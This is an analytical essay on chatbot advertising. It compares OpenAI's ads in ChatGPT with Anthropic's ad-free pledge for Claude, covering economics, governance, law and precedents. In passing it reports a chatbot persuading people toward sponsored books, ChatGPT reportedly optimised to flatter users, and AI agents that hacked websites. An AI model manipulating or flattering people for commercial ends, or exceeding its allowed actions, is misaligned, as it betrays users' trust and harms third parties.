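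*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI's researchers and outside economists, is the most detailed account of ChatGPT's use, though it covers only consumer plans. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use, and computer programming about 4%. Only about 2% of messages were about products someone could buy, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is around 50 million.

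Claude's users lean much more toward programming. In its September 2025 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of use in the Claude app. The share was higher among businesses using Claude through the API.

These studies use different categories and count different things, so the ratio of 36% to 4% is only a rough guide. Both also describe 2025, and habits have changed since. OpenAI's "practical guidance" is not comparable to the 6% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classed as personal guidance, because OpenAI's category includes tutoring and how-to questions, which Anthropic's leaves out.

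Outsiders can't easily do better. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real conversations, and that public datasets lean toward casual use. Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude this year, but it collected the data for them.

### Why a coding chat is a poor place for an ad

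An advertiser will pay for a showing according to how likely it is to lead to a sale and how much profit the sale brings. Suppose a shop makes $40 on a pair of running shoes. If it shows its ad a thousand times to people asking about running injuries, 20 of them click and one buys. The shop can then afford to pay up to $40 for those thousand showings. If it shows the same ad to a thousand people fixing a bug, perhaps two click, and it makes a sale only once in 10,000 showings. The most it can afford is then $4. (All these numbers are invented.)

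Coding conversations have some value to advertisers because programmers buy things, some of them expensive. A company that earns $2,000 from each new customer for its database software could also afford $40 per thousand showings, even if only one showing in 50,000 won a customer. But far fewer businesses want to reach someone fixing a bug than someone choosing shoes, a hotel or a mattress, and with fewer bidders the price is likely to be lower.

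Ads don't fit much of Claude's use. When a developer builds Claude into a hospital's scheduling software, Anthropic doesn't control the screen the staff see, so it has nowhere to put an ad. A coding agent may work for an hour with no one there to see an ad. A company that pays for its employees to use Claude would object if a competitor's ad appeared beside its confidential plans.

ChatGPT's conversations are closer to what advertisers already buy. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about 20% of Google's search volume, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). If that is right, ChatGPT gets many questions of the kind that made Google rich, but they may not be worth as much to advertisers. People may ask ChatGPT questions that no shop would pay to advertise beside, and still go to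 Google when they are ready to buy.

### What Anthropic gives up

Anthropic doesn't publish how many people use Claude for free, so the cost of its pledge can only be estimated as a range. Before the holidays, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $1.67 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The next table applies that amount to three possible numbers of free Claude users and compares each result with $67.8 billion, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year.

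| Free weekly users of Claude | Ad revenue a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $42 million | 0.06% |
| 100 million | $167 million | 0.25% |
| 250 million | $417 million | 0.6% |

The low figure is roughly twice the number of American adults who used Claude weekly in April, according to Epoch AI's survey. The high figure would make Claude's free audience more than a fifth the size of ChatGPT's, which seems unlikely. In the middle case, a full year of ads would bring in less than the roughly $184 million Anthropic earned on an average day in the third quarter.

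Each of Claude's free users could bring in more ad revenue than each of ChatGPT's, for instance if more of them live in rich countries. But even at ten times as much per user, 100 million of them would add only about 2.5% to Anthropic's revenue. At the $36 per user that OpenAI's forecast implies for 2030, they would add about 5% if Anthropic's other revenue stopped growing today.

The pledge also saves Anthropic the cost of building an auction, checking ads for fraud and hiring people to sell them. It also avoids the risk that ads drive away free users who would later have subscribed. If ads cost Anthropic 2% of the $9.2 billion that smaller customers bring in, the loss would be $184 million, more than it would gain from ads in the middle case.

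By a similar calculation, ads supply a larger but still modest share of OpenAI's run rate, about 4% at $2 billion. OpenAI could give up that revenue today without much effect on its finances. Giving up the expected growth would be much harder, because it has told investors that ads will supply about a third of its revenue by 2030.

The ad revenue Anthropic gives up could grow, however. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes Nate Elliott of EMARKETER, who said in June that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". But ordinary users seem to be becoming more important to Anthropic. InternetUA's *Ринкові тенденції. Claude нарощує кількість платних користувачів і скорочує відставання від ChatGPT* (2026) cites American card payments showing that the number of paying Claude users rose by about 75% between January and early May, though it remained far below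 ChatGPT's. Rijo's *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (2026) reports that 45% of new users now stay for at least six months, up from 25%. A larger and more loyal free audience would make ads more tempting, though it would also produce more subscribers.

### What each company's finances looked like in February

The economic explanation is that Anthropic gave up little by refusing ads, while OpenAI had a huge audience that cost money to serve and brought in no revenue. The rival explanation is that the companies have different values and want chatbots to be different things. Anthropic wants a place for concentrated work and private thought, while OpenAI wants an assistant for everyone.

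The late-2026 accounts can't settle this, because the companies made their choices in January and February. Anthropic looked much less secure then. It had earned $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, when it made the pledge, it had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion on revenue of $4.73 billion, by Rijo's figures. Its first profitable quarter came later, so existing profits can't explain why it refused ads.

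But Anthropic had other reasons not to worry about ad revenue. Galileo Research (2026) lists revenue run rates of over $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February, almost all of it from customers who would never see an ad. On 12 February, eight days after the pledge, Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round. Even a very successful ad business would have been tiny compared with these sums. If Anthropic had 50 million free users and expected to make a little under $3 from each, as OpenAI hoped to do with ChatGPT's free users in 2026, ads would have brought in about $140 million, or less than 1% of its annualized first-quarter revenue.

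OpenAI's position also fits the economic explanation, though not in the way its critics usually describe. In February it expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026, compared with $8 billion in 2025, and about 840 million of its weekly users paid nothing. It needed money, but the roughly $2.5 billion it forecast from ads in 2026 would have covered only a tenth of the cash it expected to use. That expected cash use has since risen to $45 billion, and ads will probably cover about 2% of it. Ads were too small to fund OpenAI this year, but they let it argue to the investors it depends on that its nonpaying users would one day be worth a great deal.

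The timing of Anthropic's pledge is harder to explain on purely economic grounds. If ads weren't worth having in February, the company could have said nothing and kept the option open. Instead it made a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Its leaders may have wanted to bind themselves, as the pledge's argument about expanding incentives suggests. But the promise was also immediately useful as marketing, because Anthropic made it the subject of its Super Bowl campaign the same week. The evidence from February fits both motives equally well.

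### What the other chatbots did

Google's example suggests that a large unpaid audience is not enough to bring ads to a chatbot. Google has more experience selling ads than anyone, and its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by August, according to Sacra. Yet in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. He was surprised that OpenAI had moved so early, and questioned how ads would fit with an assistant that people need to trust.

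However, Google was already selling ads in its AI search products, so it wasn't refusing to combine AI and advertising. It could keep Gemini free of ads because its search business pays for it, and because people looking to buy something can still see ads in search. This suggests revising the economic explanation to say that a company needs ads in its chatbot if it has many users who don't pay and no other business that can fund the chatbot. OpenAI met both conditions in February, while Google met only the first.

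Microsoft fits the explanation for Anthropic's pledge less well. Like Anthropic, it makes most of its money from businesses, and its consumer chatbot is much less popular than ChatGPT. Yet it began putting ads in the chatbot now called Copilot in 2023, long before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. So a company with plenty of business customers can afford to do without ads but doesn't have to. The most likely economic reason for the difference is that Microsoft already sold ads in its search engine, Bing, and could extend them to a chatbot at little extra cost, while Anthropic would have had to build an ad business from nothing.

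Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, can profit from chats without putting ads beside them. Since December 2025 it has used what people tell its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in every country. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may later see an ad for boots in another app. Anthropic's pledge covers what people see inside Claude, and Anthropic has no social network where it could use chats this way.

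The best evidence that worries about trust can matter comes from Perplexity, a much smaller AI search company. It introduced sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, and by February 2026 its executives were saying that it had phased ads out because they made people doubt the answers. Because Perplexity had tried ads, its decision is more informative than a promise from a company that never had. But the ads had brought in very little and Perplexity was turning to subscriptions, so it gave up only a little income for the sake of trust.

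All these positions date from around the time of the two announcements, so they are a fair comparison for the original choices, though any of the companies could change its position later. They favour the amended economic explanation. Hardly any company has refused a large sum from ads. Companies have mostly put ads where they already had advertisers or badly needed revenue, and have kept them out where another line of business could pay.

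### The advertising money behind Claude

Anthropic also depends on companies that sell ads. Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's biggest advertising businesses, are its two largest suppliers of computing, own shares in it, and resell its models. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also bought shares in November's private sale.

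The money flows in both directions. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years, by Rijo's count, so some of what customers pay for Claude will end up with companies that sell ads. Rijo also found that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from advertising. (Most of that was probably a rise in the value of its stake, not cash it could spend.)

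None of this breaks the pledge. Advertisers on Amazon have no say in what Claude recommends, and the shares Anthropic sold to its business partners in November carry no voting rights. But it does weaken the contrast between a company that depends on ads and one that has nothing to do with them, because some of the capital that lets Anthropic offer Claude without ads came from companies that earned part of their money from advertising. Google may even benefit from the pledge, because it has one fewer competitor for advertisers' budgets, but there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic.

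### How much is left for values to explain?

Its leaders' values explain very little of OpenAI's choice. Altman had called ads a last resort and said he disliked them, but OpenAI introduced them. If its leaders' tastes had decided the matter, ChatGPT would probably still have no ads. Values may have influenced the form the ads took, such as their separation from answers, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its users' trust.

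Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because its principles and its interests both favored rejecting ads. A choice that costs it real money would test its values better. It made at least one such choice when it refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. That refusal makes it more believable that Anthropic would turn down ads on principle, but doesn't show that it did.

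Another possible test is whether Anthropic promptly turns away customers who break its usage policies or commercial terms. In its S-1, Anthropic estimated that such customers provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is at least ten times what ads would earn in a year from 100 million free users, so turning these customers away promptly would cost Anthropic far more than keeping ads out of Claude.

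Values may have mattered earlier, when Anthropic chose its customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on businesses. A company that sells to businesses builds tools for work, attracts people who write code, and ends up with conversations that few advertisers would pay for. Refusing ads cost Anthropic little by February 2026, partly because of what it had decided to build years before. Its founders may have made that decision because they worried about what a mass-market chatbot would become, or because they saw that businesses would pay more. The company's 2026 finances are consistent with either motive.

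## How durable are the two companies' promises?

Either company could abandon its promise fairly easily. Anthropic can end its ad-free pledge as long as it explains why, although users would notice the ads. OpenAI uses the word "always" in its main promises, but one requires little of the company, and it could break another without outsiders knowing. The law punishes hidden ads and false claims, but companies can usually change a policy if they do so openly.

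### How each promise could end

The clause that lets Anthropic "revisit this approach" requires only that the company be transparent about its reasons. It sets no notice period and doesn't specify what would justify a change, so Anthropic could comply by explaining the change in a blog post on the day the first ad runs.

OpenAI's promises have no such clause. In January OpenAI wrote that it would "always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT", including a paid plan. In February it listed three things that "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users.

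The January promise allows more than it seems to. OpenAI could drop the free plan's Ads-Free option, put ads in Plus and keep only the much more expensive Pro plan free of them. The promise would still be literally true, whatever Pro cost. (OpenAI has also said that Plus won't have ads, but it didn't say "always".)

| Promise | What would end it | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|
| No ads in Claude | A policy change, with reasons | Immediately |
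| No advertiser influence on Claude's answers | A policy change or a secret breach | Probably not, if secret |
| A way to avoid ads in ChatGPT | Removal of the last ad-free plan | Immediately |
| Independent answers in ChatGPT | A change in training, instructions or product decisions | Probably not |
| ChatGPT conversations private from advertisers | Giving advertisers access to chats | Perhaps, after a leak or an investigation |

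OpenAI has been quick to revise its less prominent rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and mid-August. None of them altered the promises in the table.

Different financial pressures threaten the two companies' promises. Anthropic's pledge becomes more expensive to keep if ChatGPT's ads succeed. Anthropic would need about 2 billion free users for ads to equal 5% of its revenue if it earned $1.67 a year from each, which is what ChatGPT's ads were bringing in per weekly user before the holidays. It would need about 94 million at $36 a year, the figure that OpenAI's forecast implies for 2030.

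OpenAI will be most tempted to weaken answer independence if labeled ads below the answer fall far short of the forecast, because managers will then look for something that sells better. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

### What Anthropic told investors about ads

Anthropic's S-1 describes a business without advertising. Rijo found no ad tier, sponsored answers or product that sells access to Claude's audience. The cover of the filing explains at length who controls the company and its public purpose, but doesn't mention advertising.

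That is weak evidence about the future, because a registration document describes a company's business and risks and doesn't forbid new products. It does suggest that Anthropic wasn't planning a large ad launch in the next few months, since investors would have needed to know about one. A small trial might not have been important enough to disclose, because it would earn so little.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November after a record IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company must now report quarterly results to shareholders, who can compare it with companies that sell ads. If subscription growth slows, analysts will probably ask why it earns nothing from its free users.

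Outside shareholders don't have the votes to put ads in Claude. Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

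So the pledge depends mainly on what the founders want. They can resist shareholders who ask for ads, but nothing in this arrangement stops them from introducing ads themselves. Shareholders can also apply pressure by selling, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. The value of those shares matters to a company that competes for scarce researchers.

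OpenAI may soon face the same pressure. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for its own listing in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* argues that a listing would add to the demand for fast revenue growth. OpenAI has told investors to expect a great deal from ads, so its new shareholders could hold it to a specific target.

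### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them legal protection to turn down profitable ads if they think the ads would harm users. Axios suggested in June that the company's status might lead some investors to value the stock lower.

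Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't oblige its directors to turn ads down. A board could reason that ads would pay for millions more free users, and that wider access serves humanity. OpenAI makes almost exactly this argument, and its main operating company has also been a public benefit corporation since its restructuring in October 2025.

Users can't enforce the balance either. Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders with a large enough stake. For a listed company, that means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even those shareholders would probably lose, because the law protects an informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

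### When breaking a promise breaks the law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If Anthropic called Claude ad-free while secretly taking money to recommend a mattress, the claim would clearly be deceptive.

An open change of policy is much harder to challenge. If Anthropic announced in March that Claude would carry ads from May, its February 2026 promise would not have been a lie if the company meant it at the time. Someone who bought a year's subscription because of the pledge might have a claim under state consumer law or the contract, but most free users would have little to claim for.

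Old conversations are better protected than the ad-free policy itself. Since its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, an education company, the FTC has treated it as unfair for a company to apply weaker privacy terms to data it has already collected, unless users agree. Anthropic could therefore face FTC action if it introduced ads and used earlier chats to target them, even if it had announced the ads properly.

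The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

Securities law protects investors rather than users. If a company's registration document contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive. For most later statements, they have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless. Investors could have a case of this second kind if an executive denied having plans for ads while a team was building them. But they also need to have lost money, and news of ads might well raise Anthropic's share price.

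European law is stricter about labels and data. The European Union bans companies from presenting paid promotion as neutral content and from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, name who paid for it and explain why a person is seeing it. The act also bars them from targeting ads using sensitive data, such as health information, or at users they know to be minors. These rules fit social networks better than chatbots, so it is less clear how far they apply to ChatGPT.

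In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court made it very difficult to justify personalized ads under European privacy law without users' consent. OpenAI would therefore probably need a user's permission to choose an ad based on last month's remark about a missing oven, and it would need explicit permission to use a remark about an illness.

The law supports answer independence better than it supports the ad-free pledge. Hidden payment for a recommendation is generally illegal in America and Europe, whatever the company has promised, while ordinary labeled ads are legal everywhere ChatGPT shows them. But the rules on hidden payment would not clearly stop OpenAI from putting a labeled ad inside an answer. They also barely cover a chatbot that gradually mentions more products without anyone paying for a particular mention.

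### What officials did in 2026

The most detailed official questions about chatbot ads came before either company had acted. On 22 January, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies, asking for answers by 12 February. He acknowledged that OpenAI's plans included important safeguards and asked what those safeguards left out (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

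One of Markey's questions was whether OpenAI would use information from sensitive conversations for advertising, even if no ad appeared beside them. OpenAI had still not answered this on its help page in late October.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied through the press that the company's principles would "protect trust rather than optimize for engagement", according to The Verge Today (2026). Anthropic's pledge appeared eight days before the deadline and answered Markey's first question to the company, whether it intended to put ads or other paid recommendations in Claude. There is no evidence that his letter prompted the pledge. Neither company seems to have published a full written reply.

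Senator Markey later proposed a law for minors. According to his office, it would stop chatbot companies from using minors' data to profile them and restrict what the companies do with anything a minor types. The FTC, state attorneys general and private individuals could all enforce it. Adults' conversations would not get the same protection.

State officials have more power to obtain documents than a senator writing on his own. On 12 June, a coalition of attorneys general, which Stan put at 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. The subjects include advertising, user engagement, health data and the model's tendency to flatter, according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Because the investigation covers both ads and engagement, it could reveal how OpenAI chooses between versions of ChatGPT. No state appears to have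 brought a case over the ads so far.

The FTC has shown less interest in chatbot ads. It confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, but Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the news to AI agents that hacked websites and doesn't mention ads. In July the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy about political bias in chatbots' answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Markey also noted in his letters that the FTC had deleted earlier staff warnings about chatbots that exploit people's emotional attachment to sell things. The deletions don't change the law, but they make early enforcement look less likely.

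### Hitzig's warning about later incentives

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned the week the ads began and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She doesn't think ads are immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can keep it available to people who can't pay.

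She worried about advertising that draws on what people have already told ChatGPT. They confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs partly because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda. Such advertising could manipulate them in ways that researchers don't yet know how to detect. She was less worried about the first ads than about later ones, once OpenAI depended on the income.

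Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the FTC found that privacy changes advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames an advertising model that rewarded engagement. That fits the history, but Facebook might have weakened its early promises under another business model too, because a vote of all users is inconvenient for any company's managers.

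She also thought that the erosion at OpenAI might already have begun, citing reports that the company optimized ChatGPT for daily users, probably by making it more flattering. OpenAI's long-term value principle doesn't rule this out, because a company could get people to return for two minutes every day without optimizing for time spent.

Hitzig proposes three ways to keep AI widely available without relying on companies' good intentions:

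- **Cross-subsidy:** businesses that use AI for work that employees used to do pay a surcharge, which funds free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund of this kind for rural and low-income customers.
- **Binding oversight:** a board of independent experts and users' representatives decides which conversational data ads may use, and what the company must tell people.
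- **Independent control of data:** a trust or cooperative holds users' data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. She cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers can use their health records.

The surcharge would be easiest to introduce now. Before the holidays, a surcharge of about 4% on everything else OpenAI sold could have replaced its ad revenue. Under OpenAI's own forecast, it would have to be about 56% in 2030. The rate would be even higher if only business customers paid it. Those customers could also move to a competitor unless the law imposed the surcharge on every AI company.

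Each company interprets its own promise, a weakness that a board with real authority would address. Hitzig mentions Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content bind the company, but concedes that critics doubt its effectiveness. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* objects that Meta has often ignored the board. A board would also need access to OpenAI's experiments and training methods, because control over data wouldn't show whether the answers had changed.

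Data trusts would do more to protect users' privacy than to keep advertising from influencing the advice they get. A company can choose an ad from the current conversation without an archive of past ones, and a model that has learned to favor sponsors can do so without an archive too. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to any of the three proposals.

### What happened to earlier promises

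A few well-known cases can show what led companies to change such promises and how much of each promise survived. Reversals get much more news coverage than kept promises, so these cases can't show how often companies break their promises.

Google is the closest precedent for answer independence. In 1998 its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in an appendix to their paper on the search engine that ad-funded search would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". In their example, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search business paid by phone companies would find hard to justify. Brin and Page had warned about ad funding but had not promised to avoid it, and Google began selling ads two years later.

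Google kept ads separate from its ordinary search results and labeled them, as OpenAI does. But the separation became less obvious in 2013, when Google dropped the ads' colored background and relied on a small label. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service above competitors in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google did this for its own commercial benefit, and no advertiser had paid for a higher place in the ordinary results. OpenAI's promise about advertisers wouldn't clearly cover a similar bias toward ChatGPT's own shopping features.

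WhatsApp made a promise more like Anthropic's. In 2012 it published a post explaining why it didn't sell ads, and it charged many users about $1 a year instead. Facebook bought it in 2014, and WhatsApp repeated that no ads would interrupt people's messages. In 2016 it dropped the fee and began sharing some user data with Facebook, which could use the data for ads. Both founders had left by the end of 2018. WhatsApp introduced ads in 2025, in a separate tab for status updates but not in personal chats.

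WhatsApp's founders gave up control when they sold the company, whereas Anthropic's founders have kept a majority of the votes. New owners are therefore less likely to force a reversal at Anthropic, at least while the founders stay and agree with each other. WhatsApp's promise lasted 13 years, so Anthropic's first ten months are very weak evidence of how long its pledge will last.

Netflix reversed itself much faster, and without a change of owner. In July 2019 it told shareholders that being ad-free was a deep part of its brand and that rumors of a change were false. In early 2022 it lost subscribers for the first time in more than a decade, and by November it was selling a cheaper plan with ads. Customers could still pay to avoid ads, although Netflix later stopped offering its cheapest ad-free plan to new subscribers in the United States. If its growth stalled, Anthropic could also add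 a cheap plan with ads and keep its other plans ad-free. That would still break the pledge, which covers Claude as a whole.

The Swiss email company Proton kept a similar promise. It launched its service in 2014 and for its first ten years used income from paying customers to fund free accounts without ads, much as Anthropic does. In 2024 its founders made a nonprofit foundation its main shareholder to protect the company's purpose. But Proton's customers pay for privacy, which ads would damage, whereas Anthropic's business customers mostly pay for good work, and many might not mind if free users saw ads.

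Consumer Reports, a nonprofit American publisher of product tests, has refused outside advertising since 1936, but it earns commissions when readers buy products through some links on its website. The wording of Anthropic's pledge does not rule out similar commissions.
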